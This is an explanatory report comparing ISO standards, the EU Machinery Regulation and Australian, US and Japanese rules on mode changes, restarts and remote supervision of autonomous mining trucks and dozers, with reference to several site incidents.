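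ISO 17757 treats a change of mode as part of access to the autonomous operating zone. In the withdrawn 2017 edition, the clause on mode changes comes at the end of the chapter on entering that zone, after permissions and warnings. This order makes sense because someone who takes over from the cab has to enter the zone first. The clause is short and shares a page with clauses on incident recording, commissioning, documentation and training. The annex on supervision is one page long and "informative", meaning that it gives advice but sets no requirements.

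The 2019 boarding near miss shows the limits of the same edition's rule on approach-mode indicators. The trucks already had mode lights, but the operators did not observe them. Such indicators can warn a crew that a truck is unsafe to board, but they do not prevent it from moving while the crew climbs the ladder.

### Revisions under way

ISO reviewed the 2019 edition of ISO 17757 in 2024 and confirmed it without changes. ISO 15817 is older, but Standards Australia adopted a modified version of it in March 2023 as *AS 15817:2023 Earth-moving machinery*.

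Two new standards in preparation may improve transfers of control more than revising either existing standard would. One of them, ISO's draft 6135, *Earth moving machinery*, concerns the "safety of the intended functionality", which means hazards that arise even though no part has failed. The recovery collision of October 2018 may have been such a case, since the recovered truck could drive before its position appeared on the map. The draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

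That boundary will matter in cases like the 2019 near miss. The person who deactivated the last light vehicle beforehand did so deliberately, but on a mistaken belief about the trucks. A designer could reasonably be expected to foresee such a mistake during an outage. If manufacturers could treat it as abuse of the system, the standard would not cover one of the best-documented transfer failures.

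The other draft, 25366 in ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* series, is still a working draft. It would use established human factors techniques to verify automation that replaces or assists an operator. Such tests could show whether people recognise which mode a machine is in.

### The European supervisory function

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), goes further and writes the remote supervisor into law. It defines autonomous mobile machinery by its autonomous mode, in which the machine must provide all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area without an operator's permanent interaction. The Regulation separates two roles.

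| | Driver | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | The machine's movement | Supervision of an autonomous machine |
| Location | Aboard, on foot or at a remote control | Remote |
| Attention | Drives the machine | Does not watch permanently; receives information and alerts |
| Commands | All the controls needed to operate the machine | Stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state |

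A remote operator is therefore a driver, even at a console far from the machine. When a dozer supervisor drives the first push and then starts the mission, their role changes from driver to supervisor, which also changes the commands the law permits them to give.

The Regulation requires a supervisory function "where relevant". The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to dangerous situations that need their intervention. The machine must be unable to operate when the function is not active.

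Under this last rule, the supervisory function can be active while the supervisor is looking at another machine, because the Regulation defines supervision as "non permanent". The supervision clause also sets no limit on how many machines one person may oversee.

The collision at Wilpinjong is a useful test of these requirements, although European law does not apply there. The console was working when the dozer reversed into the excavator, so the supervisory function would probably have counted as active. The requirement for a complete and accurate view is much harder to meet. The excavator was missing from the supervisor's map and no alert drew attention to it, so a manufacturer could hardly call that view complete. However, the missing equipment belonged on the excavator, which the mine had brought into the area and which another manufacturer may have made. A law on the dozer's design cannot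 by itself ensure that the excavator appears on the map.

### What the supervisor may command

The supervisor may use the three permitted commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational.

Read literally, this would prevent a supervisor who had lost the camera picture from stopping the machine. That is very unlikely to be the intention, since the Regulation elsewhere requires the emergency stop to work at all times. The conditions make more sense when applied to starting and moving the machine.

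The rules on remote supervision can make it harder to deal with a breakdown. If a truck's obstacle sensor fails on a ramp, the supervisor may urgently need to move the truck out of the way, but the supervisory function must not allow this when a protective device isn't working. Somebody would have to take over as a driver, either from the cab or through a remote control system that meets the separate rules for drivers. The restriction reduces the risk from remote movement, but it may mean sending a crew to a truck on a slope.

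The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when acting on a supervisor's command. A truck that receives a start command should still respond to a person in front of it. The trucks described in the Queensland workshop set off from exception mode before they resume detecting obstacles, so they would have trouble meeting this rule if their sensors were the main protection for people nearby.

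Depending on the risk assessment, a manufacturer may confine an autonomous machine to an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, fit it with devices that detect people and obstacles, or have to do both. A fence would satisfy the first option but would not protect a recovery crew already inside it. The risk assessment should therefore treat recovery as part of normal use rather than assume that the zone is always empty.

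### Mode switches and restarts in European law

If a machine's modes need different safeguards or procedures, the Regulation requires a selector that is lockable in each position, and each position must correspond to a single mode. The manufacturer may instead restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator, which could mean a personal login. Controls that could cause a hazard must respond only to a deliberate action.

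A locked selector would probably have prevented the accidental switch to manual in 2014. But like a guard over the switch, it could also delay a check driver who needs to switch to manual, so the designer would have to provide a fast but deliberate way to unlock it.

When one control performs several actions, like the Xbox controller with three sets of commands on the drill console, the system must also display clearly which action the control will perform and ask for confirmation where necessary. Confirmation makes sense when the operator changes from setup to propel, but if the console asked for it at every movement of the stick, operators would soon confirm without reading.

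The rules on restarting are looser. A machine normally starts, or restarts after a stop, only when a person operates a control for that purpose. In automatic mode, however, it may restart without anyone's intervention if this does not create a hazardous situation. The return of a lost communication link must not create a hazardous situation either, and the machine must not start unexpectedly.

ISO 15817 is stricter about remote control, because it always requires a deliberate reset after the signal returns. A truck in tele-remote mode when the link failed would therefore wait for its operator, while the same truck in autonomous mode might start driving again.

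At Goonyella, an autonomous truck reversed towards an excavator whose operator was on foot. This was plainly hazardous, so a restart of this kind would fail the European test. But the test describes only the result. The Regulation does not specify a sensor, a call from the control room or a time limit, so the designer still has to decide how to signal to the truck that the excavator's seat is empty.

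The rules on warnings also have a gap. In general, if the person at the controls cannot check that the danger zone is clear, and the machine cannot prevent a start while someone is in it, the machine must give a warning before it starts. For mobile machinery, the Regulation limits this requirement to reversing. The requirement would cover the truck at Goonyella but not the two trucks that drove forward in the 2019 near miss. Other provisions, and the general duty not to start unexpectedly, would still apply to those two trucks.

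For five years after someone uploads safety software, the Regulation requires the machine to be able to keep a log of the software versions and of data "in relation to an intervention". The meaning of "intervention" is unclear, because the Regulation uses the word for changes to software in one clause and for a supervisor's actions in another. If it includes takeovers, the log could provide the number of transfers, which is needed to calculate incident rates and is missing from public incident records. But authorities may request the log only to check whether a machine complies, so researchers and neighbouring mines would not automatically see it.

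### When the European rules apply

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms the date and shows that the Regulation also matters in Northern Ireland.

The EU Machinery Regulation governs the design, sale and first use of machines, but leaves member states free to set rules that protect the workers who use them. It therefore does not determine who should sit at a mine's console, how long they may work or who relieves them. It can apply to a company that fits an autonomy kit to an excavator already in use. A modification counts as "substantial" if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it adds a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. An installer would have to check whether fitting the kit meets that definition, even if the work takes only a couple of hours.

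In July 2026, the European Union amended its rules on artificial intelligence in machines. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change is meant to spare manufacturers separate assessments under two laws. The change covers, for example, an AI camera system that detects people and performs a safety function. It does not alter the supervisory function.

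A further proposal, Omnibus IV, was still under discussion in June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026). It concerns digital paperwork and common technical specifications, neither of which affects who may command a machine. The European Parliament's summary lists electronic declarations of conformity among the proposal's contents.

Detailed help for manufacturers has been slow to arrive. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing harmonised standards under the Regulation, and an editorial group was still drafting the official guide, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's machinery expert group. A manufacturer that complies with a listed standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, reports that one of the guide's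 drafting groups is working on autonomous mobile machines. That group would help most by explaining what "active" supervision means when one person supervises several machines.

### Australian codes and industry guidance

Western Australia's 2015 code and New South Wales's 2020 guideline are written more for mines than for manufacturers, and both leave each mine to set its own procedures. The Western Australian code calls for procedures to check, clear and acknowledge a mode change. The New South Wales guideline calls for a risk assessment of approach, isolation and mode selection.

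Only the Western Australian code counts semi-autonomous machines as autonomous, so a company that copied a procedure for "autonomous machines" from one state to the other could accidentally leave out its semi-autonomous dozers.

The 2019 near miss shows a weakness in the Western Australian approach. Nobody thought of deactivating a light vehicle as a change to the trucks' mode, and in a sense they were right, because the automation still controlled the trucks. A procedure for acknowledging mode changes might therefore never have started. The New South Wales emphasis on approach and isolation fits this case better, since the danger began when the crew walked up to trucks that nobody had suspended. But a risk assessment helps only if the people doing it identify the right risk, and those at Wilpinjong missed the effect of adding dozers.

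After the near miss, DMIRS told mines to base their boarding procedures on the manufacturer's recommendations and to assess the conditions under which staff may override safety controls. It still referred readers to the 2015 code for further information. In March 2022, new work health and safety legislation replaced the mining safety law the department had written the code for. The code's advice may still be sound, but following it may not be enough to comply with the current law.

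The Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, published a guideline on implementing autonomous systems in 2019. It covers the whole project, including planning, preparing the workforce and bringing a system into operation. The guideline is voluntary and leaves the steps of each takeover to the mine and its supplier, so a mine could follow it closely and still have no rule about who releases a truck after an outage.

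These documents are not fully independent of one another. According to the 2017 edition of ISO 17757, ISO obtained its mining input through the guidelines group's predecessor and a Western Australian working group on autonomous machines. Agreement between the texts may therefore reflect the same experts' views, and is not separate confirmation that a measure works.

### The United States and Japan

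The main US rules predate the widespread use of driverless machines. Federal rules for surface metal and nonmetal mines require the operator of self-propelled equipment to keep control of it while it moves. Before moving it, the operator must sound a warning or effectively alert anyone in danger by other means. For a driverless truck, it is unclear whether "the operator" is the controller, the mining company or nobody.

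The horn blasts in the 2019 near miss would have nearly satisfied the warning rule, even though at least one operator was about to climb aboard. A rule written for a driver who can look around before moving protects people much less when the machine starts by itself.

In December 2023, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration issued a rule requiring mines to have a written safety program for surface mobile equipment. The program must identify hazards and consider new technology that could improve safety. A mine can set out its procedures for transferring control in this program, but the rule does not prescribe them.

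US construction rules require earthmoving equipment with an obstructed rear view to have either a reversing alarm or a worker who signals that it is safe to reverse. A driverless dozer could meet this rule with an alarm alone. At Wilpinjong, an alarm might not have warned an excavator operator who was in a noisy cab and facing the other way.

Japan's general safety rules for construction machinery are also written on the assumption that each machine has a driver. An operator who leaves the driving position must lower the bucket or other attachment to the ground, stop the engine and apply the brakes. At Goonyella, the danger came from the truck. The excavator operator had lowered the bucket before getting out, and the Japanese rule would have made only the excavator safer.

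In March 2024, Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism published a first version of safety rules for automated construction, based on areas that people stay out of while the machines operate. This approach suits an earthmoving job with a clear boundary better than a trench where pipe layers and an excavator take turns.

### How much to leave to each site

In *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (2025), machine safety researcher Marea de Koning argues that the new European rules make the manufacturer's task harder because it is still unclear which standards a highly automated machine must meet. She also points out that supervisors remain responsible for stepping in when a machine fails, and calls for research on how long-term supervision affects their well-being.

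Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024) reports her earlier objection that relying on human intervention is impractical. Boredom, confusion, limited mental capacity and too much trust in automation can make people worse at intervening. The European law partly meets this objection by requiring the machine to perform its safety functions itself. But it also requires alerts that call for the supervisor to intervene, and it does not specify how quickly a supervisor responsible for other machines can be expected to respond.

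De Koning proposes rating machines on five levels of controllability, based on how well the machine can detect a hazard and how well it can respond compared with a person's reaction time. At Wilpinjong, the dozer did not detect the excavator and the supervisor had no warning, so neither could be relied on to prevent the collision. With this method, a designer would at least have to consider that combination before the machine went to work. De Koning acknowledges that it is not yet known how effective the method is in safety design.

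There are good reasons not to put every detail in a standard. The right time limit for automatic restarts, for example, differs between a haul road and a loading area. Mines also use different control systems, so a procedure that depends on one manufacturer's light or menu would be useless on another's truck. Detailed rules can also remain in force after the technology has changed, as the American rules for equipment operators show.

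The argument is weaker for the signals and terms that people must recognise when they move between sites. In *International Mining*'s "ISO discusses its new standard for autonomy in mining", Dan Roley, a former chair of ISO's earth-moving machinery committee, stresses that machines from different manufacturers have to work together safely. A mine may use equipment from a dozen manufacturers. If the same flashing light means "safe to board" on one truck and "about to move" on another, the mine needs a local procedure to correct a problem that the manufacturers could have avoided.

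Standards could reasonably fix the names of modes, the meaning of indicator lights and a minimum rule that no machine may restart while a crew is approaching or boarding it. Each site could then set its own time limits, radio procedures and staffing. Staffing still needs outside scrutiny, because a mine saves money by giving each supervisor more machines. A regulator could require the mine to measure how long machines wait for help and how often supervisors miss alerts, and to assign fewer machines to each supervisor if the results are poor.
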